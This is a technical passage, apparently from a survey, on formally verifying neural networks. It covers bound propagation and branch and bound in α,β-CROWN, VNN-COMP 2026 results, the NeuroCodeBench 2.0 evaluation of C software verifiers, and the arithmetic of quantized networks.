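All these tools rely on the fact that a ReLU network computes a single linear function across all inputs with the same activation pattern, meaning the same ReLUs are on and the same ones are off. A ReLU that is on returns its input unchanged, and one that is off returns 0, so fixing the pattern leaves only linear layers, which combine into one. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) spells this out as part of a proof.

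In an ACAS Xu network, that function has five inputs and five outputs, so 25 coefficients and five constants replace all the weights. The pattern amounts to 300 linear inequalities on the five inputs, one for each ReLU. Checking property 3 adds ten inequalities for its input ranges and four for a violation, which means that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores. Finding an input that satisfies all 314 inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve almost instantly. Any solution is a counterexample. If there is none, the property holds for every input with that pattern.

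A smaller example shows the same steps by hand. For x in [−1, 1], let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. If the first ReLU is on and the second is off, then x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1. If the first is off and the second is on, then x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so again y is at most 1. The other two patterns can occur only at x = 0, which the first two cases already cover, so two linear programs are enough to prove that y ≤ 1.

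Verification is difficult because 300 ReLUs allow 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, activation patterns. Most of them match no input, but a verifier has to establish that without checking each one, and the verification problem is NP-complete.

### Thirteen thousand multiplications or three hundred decisions

The six hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network have 50 neurons each, so the number of weights is

5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000.

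Running the network takes one multiplication and about one addition per weight, so a bit-precise checker must encode around 26,000 operations that may round. The 2009 circuits for a multiplication and an addition have a combined size of about 8,800, which makes the formula for a single network roughly 114 million in size. An infinite-precision verifier has to handle 300 ReLUs. Multiplying by constant weights adds almost no work, because it only changes the coefficients of linear expressions.

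Knowing the activation pattern helps the bit-precise checker much less than it helps a verifier that works over the real numbers. With all 300 ReLUs fixed, the checker can drop the products involving inactive neurons, but every other operation still rounds. It also cannot replace the layers with one set of 25 coefficients, because multiplying the layers out relies on algebraic laws that do not hold in rounded arithmetic.

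These counts help explain the gap in practice, but they don't prove that the floating-point problem is harder in principle. The five inputs determine every rounding, just as they determine the state of every ReLU. A tool could also bound the total rounding error without following each bit. Even 300 yes-or-no decisions have far too many combinations to enumerate, so infinite-precision verifiers need a way to rule out large groups of them at once.

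### Bounds from intervals and from lines

Bound propagation does this by computing bounds on each neuron's output over the whole input region. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example above, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1], and interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 2. This is twice the true maximum of 1, because interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

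Linear bounds keep track of the dependence on x. If a ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU lies on or below the straight line between its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (z + 1)/2. This gives

- ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2,
- ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two lines, the x terms cancel, leaving the exact bound y ≤ 1. This single pass covers all four patterns without a split.

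In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the quantity being bounded, such as the output margin. To find a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line below it if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, or a line above it if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. Over a box of inputs, the resulting linear expression is smallest when each input is at one end of its range, so its minimum is easy to compute.

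A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign within the region. The lines are exact for stable ReLUs, so only unstable ones make the bound loose.

### Choosing the slopes

The line above an unstable ReLU has one natural position, but any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. The best slope depends on the property.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that ReLU(x) − x/2 ≥ 0 for x in [−1, 1]. The statement is true, since the expression equals half the absolute value of x. With the lower line 0, the verifier gets −x/2, which can be as low as −1/2, so the proof fails. With slope 1, it gets x/2, which can also be as low as −1/2. For a general slope, the expression becomes (α − 1/2)x, and its smallest value is

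−|α − 1/2|.

At α = 1/2 this is 0, and the proof succeeds.

A large network has at least one such slope for every unstable ReLU, and often several, because a neuron's best slope can differ from one bound to the next. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool improves them by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the search can stop at any point without making the proof wrong, though the bound may be weaker than it could have been.

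Sometimes no slope gives a tight enough bound, and the verifier has to split the problem. For example, the expression 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) equals 0 for every x. To try to prove that it never exceeds 0, the verifier puts the line x + 1 above the first term and a line 2αx below ReLU(2x). The resulting upper bound is x + 1 − 2αx, which equals 1 at x = 0 whatever the value of α.

### Splitting into cases

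If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs in the last example are active and the expression is 2x − 2x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both are inactive and it is 0 − 0 = 0. The same split proves the earlier property. ReLU(x) − x/2 equals x/2 for x ≥ 0 and −x/2 for x ≤ 0, so it is never negative.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier first tries to prove the property with bounds alone. If that fails, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into a case where that ReLU is on and a case where it is off, and bounds each case. It discards the cases that the bounds settle and splits the others again. A case discarded after ten splits on a 300-ReLU network accounts for up to 2^290 patterns. The process must end, because a case with no unstable ReLUs left is a linear program.

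Splitting was easy in the examples because the condition on the ReLU was also a limit on the input x. Deep inside a network, the condition "this ReLU is on" cuts the input box along a slanted plane, or along several, and the simple rule for minimising over a box no longer applies. The "β" in α,β-CROWN deals with this. Take the case x ≥ 0 again, where the expression is x/2, and pretend that the verifier can't shorten the interval [−1, 1]. Over the full interval x/2 falls to −1/2. But wherever x ≥ 0, subtracting βx for some β ≥ 0 can only make the expression smaller, so

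x/2 ≥ x/2 − βx.

With β = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 over the whole interval, and the proof succeeds. The verifier can also choose β by gradient ascent, and any allowed value gives a valid bound.

SuperSimple, a tool in the competition that never splits, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds with optimised slopes. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true instances. The leading tools needed branch and bound, or something equivalent, for most of the other 85.

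### Why GPUs help

Bounding a layer consists mainly of multiplying matrices, as does running or training a network on a GPU. The cases in a branch-and-bound search differ only in which ReLUs are fixed, so a GPU can bound a large batch of them together. α,β-CROWN does this with PyTorch. Solving an exact linear program for each case would give tighter bounds, but the usual algorithms take many steps that depend on earlier ones and are harder to run in large batches. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses an exact method, mixed integer programming, which represents each unstable ReLU by a variable that must be 0 or 1.

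Ladner and colleagues note that GPU-based tools combining linear bounds with branch and bound performed best in 2026, as they had the year before. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, borrows more from the solvers behind software model checkers. Like those solvers, it learns clauses from contradictions, but its clauses describe the states of ReLUs instead of single bits, so one clause may rule out many activation patterns. Clause learning is evidently compatible with fast network verification when the variables describe the network at the right level.

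### The size of the networks in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total. The leading results were:

| Tool | Instances settled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% |
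| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how capable the tools are, because nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of those instances.

Vibecheck was a new tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, using well-known techniques such as linear bounds with optimised slopes. It still came very close to α,β-CROWN, which rests on years of research. This suggests that the published methods matter more than long tuning of a particular program. It's unclear whether a similar effort would do as much for bit-precise checkers, since they have no equally successful method to copy.

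The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Based on its standard layer sizes, it has about 13.5 million ReLUs, and Manino and colleagues describe scaling beyond a "few million neurons" as a challenge. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this network, and three other tools proved at least 15. Most of the benchmarks use networks with a few thousand to a few million parameters.

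Size is a poor guide to difficulty, as results from α,β-CROWN show:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min on average | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
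| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN could not settle more than a third of their instances. They contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the benchmark's designers removed the instances that simple linear bounds could prove. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the ReLUs stable. The lattice networks are large but have only two inputs.

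One benchmark isolates the effect of unstable ReLUs. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 instances, which include the original networks for comparison. SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 instances in which the property holds.

### Easy and hard properties

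Robustness proofs become harder as the permitted change to the input grows, because more ReLUs become unstable. The classifiers in the "challenging certified training" benchmark give a sense of the current limit. Their designer trained six image networks with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 instances overall and on 14% for the worst network.

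For the competition, the designer chose 60 instances from this set and deliberately included many that were slow to solve or unsolved. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

This kind of training also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two networks trained for changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range classify about 57% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that they classify about 35% both correctly and robustly. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures are about 84% and 60 to 66%. Even a verifier that handles a million neurons may therefore prove little, because there are many images on which the network is not robust.

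The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks with weights or activations limited to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved any instance safe.

### Checking the verdicts

The organisers count a "safe" verdict as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT returned "safe" on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. ACT may have found better bounds, but some of its verdicts may also be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances with easily found counterexamples, so a wrong "safe" verdict is unlikely to be exposed, and ACT gave incorrect results on two other benchmarks.

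The organisers also recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, counting missing counterexamples as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that its team designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to produce a proof with each "safe" verdict, so that a separate program can check it.

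Counterexamples are hard to judge because the organisers check them by running the network in floating point, while most tools reason about real numbers. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran the checks on ordinary processors with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime and required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 10^−4, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to overrule another tool's "safe" verdict. They acknowledge that borderline cases may change with the numerical details of execution. Fixing the software makes the results reproducible but does not determine which answer is right on a different machine.

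### What the proofs leave out

The proofs of the ACAS Xu properties apply to the real function f, which is read from an ONNX file that does not specify the order of summation. They do not cover the compiled program on an aircraft, where each of the 26,000 operations may round its result.

The verifier's own arithmetic can also introduce errors. Katz and colleagues checked the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex after every 5,000 simplex steps and restored the equations if it exceeded 10^−6, but they say this does not guarantee soundness. α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. PyRAT's developers claim soundness against rounding only for runs on CPUs, not on GPUs.

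Tools also differ in the networks they accept. α,β-CROWN supports many kinds of layer, including those in transformers, whereas Bright, a newer tool, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Benchmark designers often change a network to suit the verifiers:

- The vision transformers have few layers, and batch normalisation replaces their usual layer normalisation, which is harder to verify.
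- The object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network at its core.
- A database index that originally used a tree of networks became a single larger network, because the tools could not handle the step that chooses between them.

In each case, the proof applies to the modified network, and anyone who deploys the original would need a new one.

The ten ACAS Xu properties each cover one advisory at a time, in chosen regions of encounters. They do not cover the logic that selects among the 45 networks, or how two aircraft move over a sequence of advisories. Proving that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter therefore does not guarantee that the aircraft will not collide.

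## Eight software verifiers on 912 neural network programs

A proof that covers rounding has to start from a program, and software verifiers, which work this way, have a poor record on neural networks. As Manino and colleagues recount, Matos and colleagues (2024) compared software verifiers with neural network verifiers in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, found that the software verifiers timed out more often, and used an infinite-precision model instead. Magalhães and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem while building C2TACO, a tool that rewrites C code for tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). Software verifiers could not prove that two matrix-multiplication algorithms are equivalent once the three-dimensional inputs grew beyond 10 × 10 × 10, so the team relied on testing.

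Measuring how often verifiers are right requires programs with known answers. Manino and colleagues published a first collection, NeuroCodeBench, in 2023. It had 607 properties, and the six leading verifiers they tried returned many wrong verdicts. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 appeared in October 2025 and was revised in 2026. It has 912 programs, and the researchers ran eight verifiers on them. All five researchers also develop ESBMC, one of the eight, but they did not change it for the study.

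### Nine categories with known answers

Each program contains one assertion, which holds in 450 programs and fails in 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right only about half the time.

| Category | What the programs check | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | Properties of the exponential, cosine, square root and five others | 42 | 16 | Every input tried |
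| Activation functions | Properties of ten functions, including ReLU and SoftSign | 44 | 13 | Every input tried |
| Neural layers | Seven kinds of layer, of size 2 to 10 | 43 | 43 | Construction |
| Hopfield networks | Recovery of a corrupted pattern of signs | 46 | 34 | Construction |
| SAT ReLU networks | Logical formulas written as networks | 48 | 48 | Construction |
| Polynomial approximation | Error of networks trained to imitate a polynomial | 48 | 48 | Every input tried |
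| Lipschitz-bounded networks | Output limits for networks with a bounded slope | 54 | 54 | Construction |
| Probability density | Three networks from VNN-COMP | 22 | 13 | VNN-COMP verdicts |
| Reinforcement learning | Three control networks from VNN-COMP | 103 | 193 | VNN-COMP verdicts |

The networks in the polynomial category have a single input, so the researchers ran each one on every floating-point number from −2 to 3, just over two billion of them, and found where its error was largest. Each program asserts that the error stays below a threshold in an interval of width 0.1 around that point. Each network has six thresholds, three above the true maximum error and three below it.

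Each SAT ReLU network encodes a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂" becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs may be any numbers between 0 and 1, so a second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over them. This term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. An input that gives a first output of 1 and a second output of 0 therefore solves the formula, and the program asserts that no such input exists. The researchers generate each formula around a chosen solution or a built-in contradiction, so they know whether the assertion holds however large the network is.

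This construction adapts the proof by Katz and colleagues that network verification is NP-complete. Manino and colleagues had to repair one step because the original condition, meant to force an input close to 0 or 1, also holds for every number between them.

Two other categories rely on theorems about the network as a function on real numbers. A Hopfield network restores a stored pattern from a partly wrong copy. Its output never falls when an input rises, so two runs at the extreme inputs give the lowest and highest possible outputs. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, two outputs are never further apart than their inputs, so one run at the centre of a region bounds the output everywhere in it.

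Rounding weakens both arguments slightly. Half of the Hopfield networks use SoftSign, whose floating-point output sometimes decreases as its input increases, so a bound placed exactly at the extreme output could fail in the last digit. Labels have been wrong before. In one Hopfield program of the first version, the output approached 1 but did not reach it for every input, and the researchers had to change the label from safe to unsafe. In two other programs, a constant was missing its exponent, so no input satisfied their preconditions.

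### From an ONNX file to a C program

The VNN-COMP networks perform tasks such as avoiding ground collisions in F-16 aircraft and flying in formation. They come as ONNX files, which don't specify the order of additions. The converter onnx2c fixes the order by translating each network into plain C. The researchers then wrote each property as a `main` function like the one for SoftSign, except that it calls an error function if the output falls outside D_out.

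The translation can create or remove violations, because the original verdicts concerned f and the program computes f̂. This was easy to check for the 208 properties that VNN-COMP tools had refuted. The researchers compiled each program and ran it on the tools' counterexamples, and in 206 cases at least one input still violated the property.

The two exceptions were the robot-navigation network described earlier, with five counterexamples, and a network for a Van der Pol oscillator, with six. None of these eleven inputs caused a violation in C. The researchers dropped both properties instead of relabelling them as safe, because other inputs could still cause a violation. The mismatch may come from rounding, or from VNN-COMP's tolerance at the time for borderline counterexamples. In the second case, f itself may not violate these properties either.

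The 125 properties labelled safe come with no input that could be run to check the label, so the researchers acknowledge that they had to trust the infinite-precision verifiers. A safe label is wrong if the verifier made a mistake about f, or if f satisfies the property so narrowly that rounding makes the program violate it. Such narrow cases are probably rare, because rounding errors in networks this small are usually tiny. That there were only two exceptions among 208 also suggests that few verdicts depend on such small differences, but this is only indirect evidence about the safe properties.

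The software verifiers have done little to confirm these labels. None of the eight settled any of the 22 safe probability-density programs. Only CBMC settled any reinforcement-learning programs, and it returned 66 correct "safe" verdicts across all nine categories, so at least 37 of the 103 safe labels for reinforcement-learning programs remain unconfirmed. If a tool produces a counterexample that works when someone runs the program, the counterexample should overrule the label.

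### The verdicts

The researchers used the versions of the tools entered in SV-COMP 2024, the annual competition for software verifiers, with the settings their developers had chosen for the competition. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores.

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
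| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers returned correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong verdicts on 3%. CBMC returned the most correct verdicts (371) but also the most wrong ones (121). ESBMC returned 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, while Pinaka returned 115 correct and 82 wrong.

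CBMC's total overstates its reliability. It returned "unsafe" for 305 of the 462 unsafe programs but also for 121 of the 450 safe ones, so 28% of its "unsafe" verdicts were false alarms. Some of the correct ones may also have been luck, because a tool that reports a violation for a bad reason is still right if the program is unsafe. Manino and colleagues note that random guessing would be correct about half the time on this benchmark.

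ESBMC's clean record is the best result in the table, but it isn't independent evidence. ESBMC's developers wrote the benchmark, and they had already corrected the tool after testing it on the benchmark's first version, which supplied about two-thirds of the programs.

Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. An engineer can expose a false alarm by running the program on the input the tool reports, but Pinaka doesn't report one. The other 10 were more dangerous because PeSCo gave a "safe" verdict on SAT ReLU networks that have a counterexample.

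### From single layers to whole networks

The success rate falls steeply as the programs grow. The averages below cover all eight tools. The last two columns show the number of correct verdicts, with the number of wrong ones in brackets.

| Category | Programs | Average correct | Average wrong | CBMC | ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 (7) | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 (33) | 27 |
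| Maths functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The software verifiers do better on single layers than on single functions because fewer of the layers call the mathematical library, which is a separate source of difficulty. The networks in the last two rows have between 64 and 512 neurons, which is tiny by the standards of infinite-precision verifiers. Those verifiers had already settled these properties in 2022.

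ESBMC reaches its limit on small synthetic networks. In the Lipschitz-bounded category, the smallest networks have layers of width 4 and, by the researchers' formula, 69 to 77 parameters. ESBMC settled 10 of the 18 programs that use these networks. It settled six more with wider layers, all unsafe, so it proved no program in this category safe if the network had more than 77 parameters.

It did somewhat better on the SAT ReLU networks, where it settled all twelve programs with five logical variables and four of the programs with eight. The five-variable networks have 122 to 322 parameters, while the largest network in the category has about 170,000.

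ESBMC's most revealing failure was on the polynomial networks, where it settled only the six simplest of 96 programs. Each network has one input, restricted to an interval of width 0.1. If that interval lies between 1 and 2, it contains about 840,000 single-precision numbers, and a loop could run a small network on all of them in seconds. The checker's general method is therefore a poor way to verify these programs. Testing every input this way would not help with the control networks, which have four to eight inputs.

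The researchers expected thresholds close to the true maximum to be the hardest to verify. This was roughly true for the Lipschitz-bounded networks, but for the polynomial networks, unsafe programs were instead easier for ESBMC than safe ones. Refuting an assertion takes only one counterexample, while proving it requires accounting for every input.

On the SAT ReLU programs, ESBMC's memory use grows with network size up to about 6,000 parameters, then drops to almost nothing. Manino and colleagues think that on larger networks ESBMC runs out of time while still unrolling the program, before the solver starts. If so, part of the limit comes from how slowly ESBMC builds its formula, which better engineering could address without any advance in solving floating-point formulas.

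### Why the tools return no verdict

Across the eight tools, 6,278 runs ended without a verdict. At least 60% of them ran out of time or memory. The true share is higher, because CBMC reports a timeout as an error.

Nearly a third of the inconclusive results came within the first few seconds, when a tool encountered an unsupported feature. 2LS stops if it detects any of a list of mathematical functions. It returned "unknown" on 894 programs, although only 180 of them call functions such as the exponential or square root. CPAchecker stopped at `memset`, a standard C function that fills a block of memory, and its error message included the setting that would have enabled it. The researchers did not change the developers' settings, so some of these failures may be easy to fix. UAutomizer's faster mode could not handle even `fabs` and `fmax`, the functions behind SoftSign and ReLU, and its slower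 bit-precise mode usually ran out of time.

These failures have little to do with the difficulty of reasoning about rounding, and the C code itself does not seem to be the main obstacle either. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024), in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, removed the assertions from an earlier version of the benchmark and automatically made small changes to the code, producing about 81,000 programs. They then used ESBMC to look for memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array. With a limit of 300 seconds per program, ESBMC handled these checks much more easily than the original assertions, though many programs still timed out.

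The contrast makes sense for a feedforward network. Its array indices depend on loop counters, not on the input values, so a verifier can check memory accesses without analyzing most of the arithmetic, but it needs that arithmetic to check an assertion about the output.

### Mathematical functions with arbitrary values

Many wrong verdicts came from calls to math functions, such as `tanhf` and `expf`, that the verifier could not define. C programs call these functions from a library whose code the verifier may not have, and the C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation. The benchmark's answers assume correctly rounded results, meaning the exact value rounded once.

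CBMC usually lets an undefined function return any value, though it sometimes limits the value to a sensible range. For example, one program in emanino's *NeuroCodeBench 2.0* repository asserts that `tanhf` never returns more than 1. If `tanhf` may return anything, a checker can use 2 and report a violation that no computer would produce. Limiting the range helps with only some properties. CBMC restricts the cosine to values between −1 and 1, which is enough to prove that it never exceeds 1. But the assertion that cos(x) equals cos(−x) could still fail, because the two calls may return different values.

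This substitution adds behaviour that the real program lacks and removes none, so on its own it can cause false alarms but not false proofs. As expected, all of CBMC's and Pinaka's errors on the 58 maths-function programs were false alarms; each tool was right 22 times and wrong 33 times. UAutomizer sometimes detects the problem and returns "unknown", with a message that it has approximated `tanhf`.

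CBMC gave 24 wrong verdicts on SAT ReLU networks. Undefined functions don't explain these errors, because the programs don't call any. The researchers ran the programs on CBMC's counterexamples and saw no violation, but they did not find what caused the errors.

### Supplying the missing library

If undefined functions cause the false alarms, supplying the functions' code should remove the alarms. The researchers tested this with two open-source libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. MUSL uses well-established algorithms with small errors, and ESBMC already contains parts of it. CORE-MATH returns correctly rounded results, but often computes in double precision first. Its sine and cosine use 128-bit numbers, which most of the verifiers can't handle, so the researchers left those two functions out.

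The table gives correct verdicts on all 912 programs, with wrong ones in brackets.

| Tool | No library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 (121) | 354 (25) | 375 (69) |
| Pinaka | 115 (82) | 123 (5) | 112 (24) |
| ESBMC | 162 (0) | 147 (3) | 131 (0) |
| PeSCo | 49 (10) | 46 (45) | 48 (10) |
| CPAchecker | 37 (0) | 46 (17) | 39 (0) |
| UAutomizer | 36 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
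| 2LS | 14 (0) | 0 (0) | 13 (0) |
| DIVINE | 9 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| All eight | 793 (225) | 716 (95) | 718 (103) |

MUSL removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka, which confirms the diagnosis for those two tools. The 25 errors that CBMC still made probably include the 24 on SAT ReLU networks, which don't use the library. CBMC also lost 26 correct "unsafe" verdicts, some of which had presumably been right by luck, and gained nine correct "safe" ones.

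Including the library code reduced errors but did not lead to more solved programs. On the 180 programs that call the library, CBMC returned 169 verdicts without the code and only 57 with MUSL. When the code is included, each call adds a whole numerical algorithm to the formula. Double precision makes the formula even larger, and the researchers suspect that this is why CPAchecker and PeSCo solved fewer programs with CORE-MATH than with MUSL.

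The extra code made other tools perform worse. PeSCo's wrong "safe" verdicts rose from 10 to 27, and UAutomizer stopped returning any verdicts, even on programs that use only ReLU. ESBMC gave three false alarms, which the researchers confirmed by running the programs.

A network that uses only ReLU avoids most of these problems, but the tools did no better on the large ReLU networks. Complete support for the library would therefore make the verdicts more trustworthy, but it would not be enough for the tools to handle large networks.

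### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

Old competition entries allowed the researchers to run nine years of ESBMC on the same 912 programs.

| Version | Correct | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
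| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The jump in 2022 came from a bug in ESBMC's k-induction, a method that proves an assertion for any number of loop steps by showing that if it holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next step. The 2022 version returned "safe" for more than half of the unsafe programs. Nobody noticed the bug until the first NeuroCodeBench exposed it in 2023, and the 2024 version gave no wrong verdicts.

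Counting only correct verdicts would make the two faulty versions of ESBMC look like its best. The repair cut the number of correct verdicts by more than half. The 2025 version regained some of them but gave ten wrong "safe" verdicts. The 2026 version was free of errors again, but it gave only 114 correct verdicts and timed out on the other 798 programs. ESBMC is now far more trustworthy on these programs than it was in 2018, but it solves hardly more of them.

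The first benchmark had a similar effect on other tools. SV-COMP added it to its 2024 tasks, and several teams told the researchers that they had fixed many wrong verdicts before the competition. These fixes are useful, but they also mean that the 2024 tools were already adapted to many of the programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0.

### The latest competition

NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined SV-COMP in 2026. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) places the neural networks in a category called Floats, together with scientific loops and other numerical programs. A correct proof earns two points and a correct violation one, while wrong verdicts cost points. According to the official results from SV-COMP (2026), the category had 1,400 valid tasks and a maximum score of 2,371:

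| Tool | Score |
|---|---|
| ESBMC | 1,009 |
| VeriAbsL | 876 |
| CPAchecker | 824 |
| UAutomizer | 757 |
| Pinaka | −351 |
| CBMC | −785 |

ESBMC earned most of its first-place score on programs other than neural networks. If the competition version performed as it did in the historical comparison, its 59 correct proofs and 55 correct violations on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 were worth 173 points, and at least 800 points came from other programs. CBMC and Pinaka scored below zero, which confirms that they still returned many wrong verdicts on floating-point code, but neither entry had an active team.

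The "safe" verdicts in this category also get less scrutiny than those elsewhere in the competition. Verifiers normally support a verdict with a witness, a file that a separate tool can check. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) list Floats among the categories that accept witnesses only for violations. The competition can compare a "safe" verdict with the expected answer, but for the programs from VNN-COMP, that answer came from an infinite-precision verifier.

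## Verifying networks that compute with small integers

Software verifiers must handle mathematical libraries, general C code and floating-point rounding together, so their failures do not show which of these limits them most. Quantized networks, which compute with few-bit integers, help separate the causes. The tools in this section reason about those integers exactly, but they are designed for neural networks rather than arbitrary programs. If bit-precision itself prevented verifiers from scaling, these tools would also fail on tiny networks.

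Quantized networks are also useful in themselves, because integer arithmetic is fast and uses little power. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, mention Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, a chip for running 8-bit networks.

### The arithmetic of one layer

A quantized network stores a real number a as the integer nearest to 2^F × a, where F is the number of bits after the binary point. With F = 4, the number 0.6 becomes 10, since 0.6 × 16 = 9.6. In the scheme that Henzinger and colleagues use, a neuron's output then takes three steps:

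1. Multiply the integer inputs by the integer weights and add everything up, including an integer bias: s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.
2. Divide by a power of two and round down: t = ⌊s / 2^k⌋. In hardware this is a shift to the right by k bits.
3. Clip the result to the available range: y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, t)).

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8 and −0.3, bias 0.1, and inputs 0.6 and 0.5. With F = 4 fractional bits, the weights become 13 and −5 and the inputs 10 and 8. The product of two numbers with four fractional bits has eight, so the bias also needs eight and becomes 26. The sum is 13 × 10 − 5 × 8 + 26 = 116. Dividing by 16 gives 7.25, which rounds down to 7. A 6-bit output can hold 0 to 63, so clipping changes nothing. The 7 stands for 7/16 = 0.4375, while the exact answer is 0.43.

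The sum in the first step is exact as long as the register is wide enough. The product of two 8-bit integers fits in 16 bits, and a sum of 784 such products fits in 27 bits, so an ordinary 32-bit register is enough. The neuron rounds only once, in the shift at the end, whereas a floating-point neuron with 784 inputs can round more than 1,500 times. The machine can also add the terms in any order and get the same integer, so a proof about a quantized network does not depend on the summation order.

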